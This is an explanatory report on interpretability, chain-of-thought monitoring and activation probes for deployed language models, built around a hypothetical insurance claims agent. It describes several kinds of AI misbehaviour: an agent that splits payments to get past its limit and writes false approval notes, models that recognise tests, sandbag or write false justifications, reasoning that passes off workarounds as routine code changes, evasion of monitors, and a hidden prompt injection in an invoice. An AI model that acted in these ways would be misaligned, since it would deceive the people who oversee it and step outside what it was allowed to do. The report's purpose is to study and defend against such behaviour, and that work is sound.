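# Making frontier language models legible: what interpretability and transparency can and cannot offer those who deploy them

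## What does it mean to make a language model legible, and who needs it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer customers, write software and search records, and increasingly let them take actions such as sending messages, changing files and approving payments. The most capable, called frontier models, come from a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of these developers can explain in detail why its model gives one answer rather than another. Engineers choose the design, data and training procedure, but the procedure sets billions of numbers that no person picked. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, likens this to growing a plant, where people control the water, light and trellis but the resulting structure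 is hard to predict or explain.

Researchers and developers can make a model easier to inspect in several ways. They can read the reasoning it writes before it answers, classify or translate the numbers it computes internally, break the computation into parts that a person can name, or publish documents about how they built and tested it. How useful these methods are depends on who is inspecting the model and what they need to find out.

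### How a model produces text

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 entries. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model.

At each position in the text the model carries one running vector from layer to layer, known as the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite that vector; it adds to it, in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, if *x* is the vector that enters the layer at one position, then

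*x′* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. In "the pipe burst and it flooded the kitchen", attention can carry information about the pipe to the position of "it". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a set of neurons that works on one position at a time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The more strongly a neuron fires, the more of its vector it adds.

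After the last layer the model gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ for how well it would come next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. A one-page letter takes several hundred rounds.

The weights are the numbers in the lookup table and the layers. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user until the developer trains the model further. The activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and they change with every text. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and record every activation, but it is hard to know what the activations mean. A model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers produces 3.2 billion residual-stream values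 while it processes a claim file of 5,000 tokens, and none of them is labelled.

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They generate it the same way as any other text. Since each token goes back in as input, a model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. But much of the computation happens inside the layers and never becomes a token, so a chain of thought is evidence about what the model computed, not a transcript of it.

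Researchers can also intervene in the computation by steering. They choose a vector *v* that corresponds to some concept and replace *x* with *x* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength and a negative *α* suppresses the concept. One simple way to get such a vector is to average a model's activations over many texts about the concept, such as cats in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. In the best-known demonstration, researchers amplified a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Anthropic's model called Golden Gate Claude. Amodei recalls that it brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Steering is a useful test of causation. A pattern may appear whenever a model writes about bridges without affecting anything the model does, but if turning the pattern up or down changes the output, the pattern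 has some effect.

### Legibility, interpretability and transparency

People often use "legibility", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, which hides some practical differences. A model is legible to the extent that a person can tell, from the available evidence, what it is doing and why. This depends on the observer as well as the model, so the same model can be fairly legible to its developer and barely legible to a customer.

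Interpretability, the study of a model's internal representations and computations, is one way to make a model legible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it somewhat more broadly, as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. They include mechanistic interpretability, which relates a network's internal mechanisms to its behaviour. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

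Transparency is disclosure by those who built or tested a model. A developer can be transparent about a model it does not understand by publishing every test it ran, including the failures. It can also learn something important from the model's activations without disclosing it.

The distinction between black-box and white-box methods also matters for anyone buying a model. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights. Amodei thinks black-box testing falls short for the worst cases because questioning a model that may be deceitful is like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. One can learn something from the answer, but nobody should rely on it.

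### Four uses, in one claims department

A hypothetical home insurer uses a language model to handle claims. The model reads the claim form, the policy and the repair invoices, asks for missing documents, pays claims of up to £1,000 on its own and passes larger ones to a person.

An insurer's language model refuses a claim for a burst pipe, citing the policy's exclusion of gradual leaks, although the plumber reported that the pipe had split overnight. The claims manager wants to know what caused the error. The model may have overlooked the plumber's report, misapplied the exclusion, or reacted to the word "drip" in the claimant's letter. Each cause needs a different fix, but the refusal letter would look the same in all three cases.

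Monitoring live use is a different task, because the insurer wants an alarm before it pays a fraudulent claim. A fraudster might hide white text on a white background in an invoice, instructing the agent to treat the claim as already approved. The volume of documents matters more here than the depth of the explanation. If 20,000 harmless documents arrive in a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in a hundred produces 200 false alarms, and staff will soon stop looking at them.

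Then, over a weekend, the agent pays 60 claims above its limit by splitting each into instalments of less than £1,000, and it falsely writes in the files that a supervisor agreed. Investigators need to establish whether the model lost track of the limit, copied a practice from an old file in its context, or represented the limit and worked around it. They cannot settle this from the written record alone, because that record includes the false notes.

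Finally, the insurer wants to raise the limit to £10,000, and its risk committee asks for assurance before release. This is the most demanding use because the assurance must cover documents that nobody has sent yet, whereas after an error, an alarm or an incident the insurer has a particular text to examine. The committee can order tests, but some models can distinguish a test from real work and behave better in the test.

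Amodei argues that opacity already keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, because nobody can set firm limits on the errors a model might make, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He adds that opacity is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

### Three kinds of deployer

A deployer is anyone who puts a model to use. It may be the developer, which runs the model in its own products and inside its own company. It may be a company that hosts open weights, which a developer has released for download, on machines it controls. Or it may be a customer that sends text to someone else's servers through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. The insurer could be an API customer or host an open-weight model itself, and that choice largely determines which methods it can use.

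The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "deployer" more narrowly, as a person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company that develops a system or a general-purpose model and places it on the market under its own name is a "provider". A developer that sells access to its model is therefore a provider, and is also a deployer only when it uses the system in its own work. The insurer is a deployer either way. A firm that only rents out computing power for open models may well be neither. The Act assigns different disclosure duties to each role, so contracts that use its terms need careful drafting.

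What each kind of deployer can normally see is roughly this:

| Evidence | Developer | Company hosting open weights | API customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, within its data-retention terms | Yes | Yes, for its own use |
| Reasoning summaries | Yes | Can produce its own from the full text | Often |
| Full written reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the model writes any | Usually not for closed models; often for open models on a third party's servers |
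| Activations | Yes | Yes, with suitable software | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Seldom; few open models come with their data | No |
| Documents | Internal and published | Published ones | Published ones, plus whatever the contract grants |

Some contracts and products depart from this pattern. A large customer can negotiate for more access, and a developer can run a white-box monitor on a customer's behalf and pass on only the alarms. Still, the right-hand column describes the position of most organisations that buy a frontier model. They can carry out almost none of the research on model internals on the model they use, so they depend on the developer to do it and report it honestly. An organisation that hosts an open-weights model can examine the activations itself, but it must find its own interpretability staff.

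### How the research changed its aims

Amodei traces mechanistic interpretability to Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who tried at Google and then at OpenAI to open up neural networks and account for all their pieces. In image models of the 2010s, researchers found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, and could sometimes trace how they connected. A car detector, for example, responded to wheel detectors firing below the car. This was harder in language models, where most neurons appeared to mix many unrelated words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, seemed to offer a way to separate these concepts. Anthropic used them to extract more than 30 million patterns, called features, from a mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold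 a billion concepts or more.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal and a date for this programme. The long-run aim was an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any faults, and scan again. Anthropic's stated goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also bet strongly on reaching the MRI stage within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the bet can both hold only if detecting "most model problems" takes much less than the full scan. He saw interpretability as in a race with AI progress, because he thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He conceded that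 even identifying every concept in a model would leave a gap between the theory and its practical value. Because the scan was so undeveloped, he saw no sense in a law requiring it. He proposed that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that another leading group, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had turned from the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Their method relies on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that give quick feedback and stand in for the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make a researcher more confident of progress towards that goal.

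Their leading example came from Anthropic's usual alignment tests, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. This showed that the 0% could not be trusted, and the researchers did not need a complete account of the model to show it. The 8% is not an estimate of how the model behaves in real use, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness and may have had other effects.

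The DeepMind team also had reasons from its own work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but nobody could tell from that score what the tool was good for. When the team tried practical tasks, several results were poor. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues also looked back over the field and saw that its useful applications all rested on very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. They acknowledged that their new programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, which did not much concern them. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda himself considers the most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to deep and reliable knowledge of what AI systems are thinking.

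Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically worked towards fully understanding neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

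Lindsey's reasons have more to do with events than with research method. One is monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported signs that the written reasoning of their newest models reveals less than that of earlier ones. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such cases often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the public needs an explanation it can understand.

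The new priorities are more useful for the insurer's live monitoring, error tracing and incident investigation than for its risk committee. The committee wants grounds for believing that no serious fault remains, and a tool that has been shown to work on known kinds of fault provides only weak evidence of that.

### The case for the larger aim

Neither announcement is evidence that complete understanding is impossible. The two teams were deciding where they could do the most good in the time they expect to have, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* grants that more ambitious goals might still work with time and investment. Researchers also did not abandon the older programme. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on pragmatic interpretability, while Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimated 100 to 200 for the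 older programme. Both estimates are rough and date from around the time of DeepMind's announcement.

Critics of the turn doubt that measurable tasks are as safe a guide as they look. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, points out that a proxy task can stop tracking the goal it stands for without anyone noticing, and that the advice to test one's own proxies doesn't specify when, how or by whom this should be done. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a related worry about incentives. Work on model internals takes extra resources, yet under the new rules it has to beat black-box methods that don't need them. Work then survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it taught anyone how the model functions.

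A commenter on the DeepMind post raised the more basic objection that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. Both can be right about the history of science. The disagreement that matters here is about how much time researchers have, since someone who expects very powerful systems within a few years has reason to discount research that might take twenty.

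The most interesting argument for persisting comes from recent evidence. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claimed that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons jumble unrelated concepts together. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They found that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function, often with small related offshoots. If that holds up, neurons are much easier to interpret than the field assumed when it turned to sparse autoencoders, and one of the obstacles behind the retreat looks smaller. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, also found individual neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had supposed, and could use them to steer models about as well as with trained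 methods. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's findings as a historic moment, while thezvi calls them an important update but rejects the idea that interpretability is about to be solved. The more cautious reading seems right for now, because knowing what most neurons do individually is far from knowing what millions of them do together when an agent decides whether to pay a claim.

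## How far can a model's written reasoning be trusted?

Of all the evidence about what a model is doing, its chain of thought is the easiest to examine. It is in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read it without access to the weights, and OpenAI already uses it to catch its own models cheating on tasks. The insurer could read its claims agent's reasoning in the same way, if it can get the text. It would first have to decide what it wants to find out, because reasoning that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

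### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real causes of the answer. It can be monitorable without being faithful, because an observer only needs to detect one property from it, such as whether an agent has exceeded its payment limit. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. They give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. The text is not fully faithful because it omits a step the model used, but any monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow the working. They consider full faithfulness too strict a standard for a safety layer, and hard or even impossible to measure.

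A monitor reading a model's reasoning can miss a relevant fact because the reasoning leaves it out, or because the reasoning includes it in a form the monitor does not understand. Monitorability therefore depends on both the property being monitored and the monitor. The same passage might make it obvious that an agent is about to delete a file but give no clue why it favoured one claimant over another.

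A claims manager who wants to know why the model refused a burst-pipe claim needs its written reasoning to be faithful, at least about the one cause that mattered. Someone watching for fraudulent payments needs only for the reasoning to read differently when the agent is about to pay a fraudulent claim.

### Why a model would write down anything useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives the standard argument for expecting a model's written reasoning to be informative. Information moves only upwards through the layers, and attention at each layer can use only what earlier positions computed at lower layers. A result that first appears in the last layer therefore cannot get back to the first unless the model writes it down as a token. This limits a model with 80 layers to 80 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it must write something. If a task needs a longer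 chain of dependent steps, the model has to put intermediate results into the text, where a monitor can read them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas in its reasoning if the developer rewards only the outcome and never the reasoning itself. He writes that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The company hid the raw reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it.

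The architectural argument covers only the reasoning a task requires, and many harmful acts require little. An agent that wants to get £2,400 past a £1,000 limit only has to split it into three payments, and no current model needs to write out that division. Even on a hard task, the model has to write out the difficult part but can leave out its motive. If it works through forty payments, each depending on how much of the policy limit is left after the last, the balances will probably appear in the text, but the model need not mention that it is favouring the claimant.

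The difficulty of a task also varies from model to model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that prevented the company's new flagship model from reasoning in text. Astra could still do far more than earlier models under the same restriction, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room for working in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a setting without reasoning, but a model that needs less written reasoning can also produce less of it when its reasoning is unrestricted.

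The incentive argument fails when the reward depends on the text of the reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI accidentally rewarded models based on their reasoning in some of its training, and later concluded that this was unlikely to have made the reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra was not under significant direct pressure of this kind. Indirect pressure is harder to prevent because, as Pachocki notes, a modern agent's reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool calls and messages to people and other AI systems,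 many of which developers have to supervise.

Models can also alter their written reasoning when told that someone is watching it.

### The hint experiment

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers tested faithfulness by giving two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, hints about how to answer test questions. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers knew one cause of that answer and could check whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Researchers usually can't make this comparison because they don't know the real causes of a model's answer.

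On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention that they had followed the hints.

Both models are now old, so the percentages don't show how often current models disclose what influenced them. Anthropic's way of counting is also open to challenge. In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned. For instance, a model might consider the hinted option first and dismiss each of the others in half a line. For some of the models they studied, more than half of the explanations counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint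 were faithful by other measures. For a model that mentions the hint 25% of the time, a correction of that size would raise the share counted as faithful to more than 60%.

Their objection seems right but limited. A model can leave a cause unnamed without hiding its effect, and a test that counts mentions can't distinguish the two. But the objection is a weaker defence of the models that wrote false justifications, and it would not satisfy the claims manager. Suppose the word "drip" in the claimant's letter pushed the model towards the leak exclusion, and every written step then favoured that exclusion without quoting the letter. Zaman and Srivastava might well count that reasoning as faithful, but the manager would still not know what to fix.

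### Measuring what a monitor can detect

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that uses a second model instead of counting mentions. One model performs a task, and the other, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare that answer with the known correct one. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released the scoring code and most of the test sets so that other developers could report the same measure.

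In intervention tests, the researchers change one thing in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. This is Anthropic's design, scored differently. In process tests, they choose tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems will solve, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, they ask about a property of the result that they can check independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests.

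They also vary which information the monitor gets. A reasoning-only monitor gets the inputs and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor gets the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results, but no reasoning, and a full-context monitor gets all of these.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. OpenAI's metric, g-mean², is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

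g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 attempts at a task and cheats in 20 of them. The monitor flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 15/20 = 0.75, its true negative rate (TNR) is 72/80 = 0.90, and its score is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. A monitor that flagged nothing would classify 80 of the 100 attempts correctly but score 0, because its TPR would be 0. One that flagged attempts by coin toss would score about 0.25.

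A monitor can score well on this metric and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. With a TNR of 0.90, the insurer would get 2,000 false alarms on a day with 20,000 harmless documents. The metric is good for comparing models, but a deployer planning live monitoring should ask for the two rates separately.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model may give the hinted answer for its own reasons. The researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of runs that give the hinted answer in each condition, the effect of the hint is

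TE = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it. Then TE = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing by *p*₁, the rate with the hint, gives 0.67, so the hint caused the answer in about 12 of the 18 runs. In the other six, the model would probably have given the same answer anyway, so a monitor's score should not drop for finding no influence in them.

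With so few runs, chance can distort the estimated effect of a hint. A hint with no effect will still have an estimate above zero about half the time, and the metric will then penalise the monitor for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues corrected for this in the 2026 release. They use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect counts, which requires an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and calculate the score from only the remaining 40%. If they used the same runs for both steps, the chance results that helped an effect pass the threshold would also inflate the estimate used in the score.

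The correction changed at least one finding. OpenAI had earlier tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) at successive stages of a large reinforcement-learning run, and monitorability appeared to drop late in training. When the researchers read the transcripts and applied the new filter, they found that the model was by then hardly sandbagging in the test, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. Without that check, the drop could have been mistaken for the model learning to hide what it was doing.

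### GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor

OpenAI used this suite to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in what it calls non-adversarial conditions, where nobody pushes the model to evade the monitor. It compared them at equal reasoning lengths, since longer reasoning generally gives a monitor more information. Reasoning-only monitors did worse on Astra at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as reasoning grew longer. Full-context monitors also did significantly worse on Astra at most lengths, but action-only monitors did better on Astra.

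GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in all these tests, so it judged its own reasoning as well as Astra's. This could bias the measured gap between the two models in either direction. Sol may interpret its own phrasing more accurately, which would exaggerate the gap, but it may also overlook problems in its own reasoning that it would catch in Astra's, which would shrink it.

Most of the loss occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. More of its chains than Sol's are empty or nearly empty. The difference is greatest when both models run at medium effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower in almost every test. Several of the gaps largely close when Astra writes at length. For a deployer that can choose the setting, raising the reasoning effort therefore improves legibility somewhat, as well as the answers.

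Even when its chain of thought was long, Astra gave what looked like an independent rationale for answers that the researchers' intervention had shifted. This happened in the Patient Opinion health test and in a test of destructive actions, so the length of the reasoning does not explain everything. Anthropic found something similar with its hints in 2025. In coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's milder wording consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

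The better result for action-only monitors is weaker than it looks. OpenAI examined the five environments with the largest gains and found a clear improvement in two, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. One of these was Patient Opinion, where Astra's reasoning became less candid even as its answers became more so. In a third environment, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully. The gains in the other two came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

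OpenAI expects a model's actions alone to reveal the most destructive behaviour. Sandbagging is harder to detect this way, because poor work looks much the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on some of OpenAI's biological tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. This is a guess that cannot be settled from the scores, but could be settled by reading the model's chain of thought, provided it is honest.

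A model's written reasoning can still supply evidence that its actions do not. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In the runs most likely to end in a violation, Astra considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time, yet often attacked targets outside it. Whoever investigates the insurer's split payments would want this kind of evidence. But a monitor should not take a mention of a rule in the reasoning as a sign that the model will follow it.

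In its reasoning during those runs, Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. OpenAI later counted how often six of its models wrote down such suspicions. The count excludes any they did not write down. According to Exame, written suspicions appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real use in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

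### Why newer models write less of it down

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published a study of how training had changed monitorability from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study found that newer models can increasingly solve complex problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. This is partly because the models are more capable, and partly because of design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power.

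The study uses two proxies: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control its reasoning on request. Testers measure this control with harmless instructions, such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase letters. It has risen quickly, according to OpenAI's September figures. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of such instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%.

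Neither proxy measures concealment. A model may write out its working even when it could solve the problem silently, and being able to write in lowercase does not show that it would hide a theft. In separate trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors, so the researchers treat both measures as indirect signs of risk. Astra does score higher than Sol on both control and evasion, but two models are too few to show that greater control led to more evasion.

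In the Astra card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture had not caused the rise in control. It found that control rose along with what the model could do without reasoning. This is consistent with the later study, because architecture could affect how much a model computes without writing it out, and therefore how much it writes, without making the model better at following instructions about its text.

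Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can also raise costs. Earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor in this case, but it takes more computing power and time. An insurer that handles thousands of claims a day would pay extra for each claim, which gives both the insurer and its suppliers a reason to keep the reasoning short.

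### When more reasoning makes the monitor worse

OpenAI's tests generally show that a monitor does better when it can read a model's reasoning, but AISI found a case where it did worse. In a security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and read records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame, which draws on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

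The monitor's TPR fell from 0.81 to 0.49 when it was given the reasoning, but its g-mean² (TPR × TNR) also depends on the false alarm rate, which these figures don't include. With the reasoning, the score could not exceed 0.49, even if the monitor raised no false alarms. Without it, the score is 0.81 × TNR, which is above 0.49 whenever TNR is above about 0.6. The reasoning therefore made this monitor worse on OpenAI's own measure, unless the action-only version wrongly flagged about 40% or more of innocent records.

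OpenAI does not report how many records the comparison used or why the monitor got worse. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning gave an innocent-sounding account of the actions, perhaps by describing a workaround as a reorganisation of the code, and the monitor accepted it. AISI also raises the possibility that models from one family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

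One simulation of unknown size does not overturn the general result. Other researchers at ICML found situations where reading the reasoning exposed problems that an action-only monitor had missed. But the AISI result is a reason not to rely on a single monitor that sees both actions and reasoning. A deployer with access to the reasoning could run two monitors, one that sees only actions and one that sees both, and raise an alarm when either flags a problem. This would have missed at most 19% of the violations in AISI's simulation, but it would also raise more false alarms.

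### The dispute over what is left

Nobody in this dispute claims that written reasoning is as useful as it was. Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. He now writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He still considers it critical for studying models of Astra's class, hopes that research can restore some of that ability, and wants to combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activations. He also expects confidence in monitoring to become the bottleneck for AI progress, and argues for slowing development where that confidence is missing.

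Outside commentators think OpenAI has drawn conclusions that its evidence does not support. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* praises the company's statements on the subject but says they seem to play down how much has been lost. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* disputes the claims that Astra cannot hide its working inside innocent-looking text and that its better behaviour in tests is good news about its alignment.

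The critics have the better case on hidden working. OpenAI found no sign of the ability to hide working, and infers that a model that must reason to do harm will probably leave a trace. If so, undetected harm would be largely confined to easy tasks. But OpenAI also reports that Astra, when asked, can underperform in tests without a specialised monitor detecting it. When such a model fails a test, the failure is weaker evidence of inability than it would be for a model that could not underperform undetected.

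The evidence on whether Astra behaves better is more favourable to OpenAI. In a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks inside the company, its monitor raised 34 serious flags on Astra and 73 on Sol. Fewer flags can mean fewer violations or fewer detections, and Astra was harder to monitor in OpenAI's own tests. But if both models committed violations at the same rate, then, leaving false alarms aside, the monitor must have been less than half as likely to catch a violation by Astra as one by Sol. Such a large drop in detection is harder to believe for the acts in question, such as deleting cloud data or disabling monitoring, which leave visible traces in the record of actions, than for subtle faults. The simulation is therefore decent evidence that Astra commits fewer flagrant violations in ordinary work, but it provides little evidence about sandbagging.

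thezvi went further after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. He sees no plan to fix the problem and expects the monitoring to have little value, now or soon, where it matters most. "No plan" is unfair to the September card, in which OpenAI lists research into the causes, into training that encourages monitorable reasoning and into monitors that use activations. The company also promised there not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not give a figure for the limit, so outsiders have no way to tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

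## Can a classifier on the model's activations watch live traffic?

OpenAI is looking into monitors that use activations to make up for what models no longer write down. Google DeepMind and Anthropic already run such monitors on what customers send. Most are built on the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers originally used to study models. Barez and colleagues say probes were most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from one layer's activations. A monitor applies the same technique to a property that matters more to a deployer, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack.

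### Building a probe

Suppose the insurer hosts an open-weight model and wants an alarm for documents that contain hidden instructions to approve a claim. Its staff first collect documents and label each one 1 if it contains such an instruction and 0 if not. They then run every document through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the model. This gives them a vector *h* of perhaps 8,000 numbers for each token.

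They then look for a vector of weights *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*, so that

score = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

comes out near 1 for documents with hidden instructions and near 0 for the rest. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function *σ*, called the sigmoid, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A fitting program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which is −ln(score) for a document labelled 1 and −ln(1 − score) for one labelled 0. Giving a document with a hidden instruction a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while giving it 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe in this example has 8,001 adjustable numbers.

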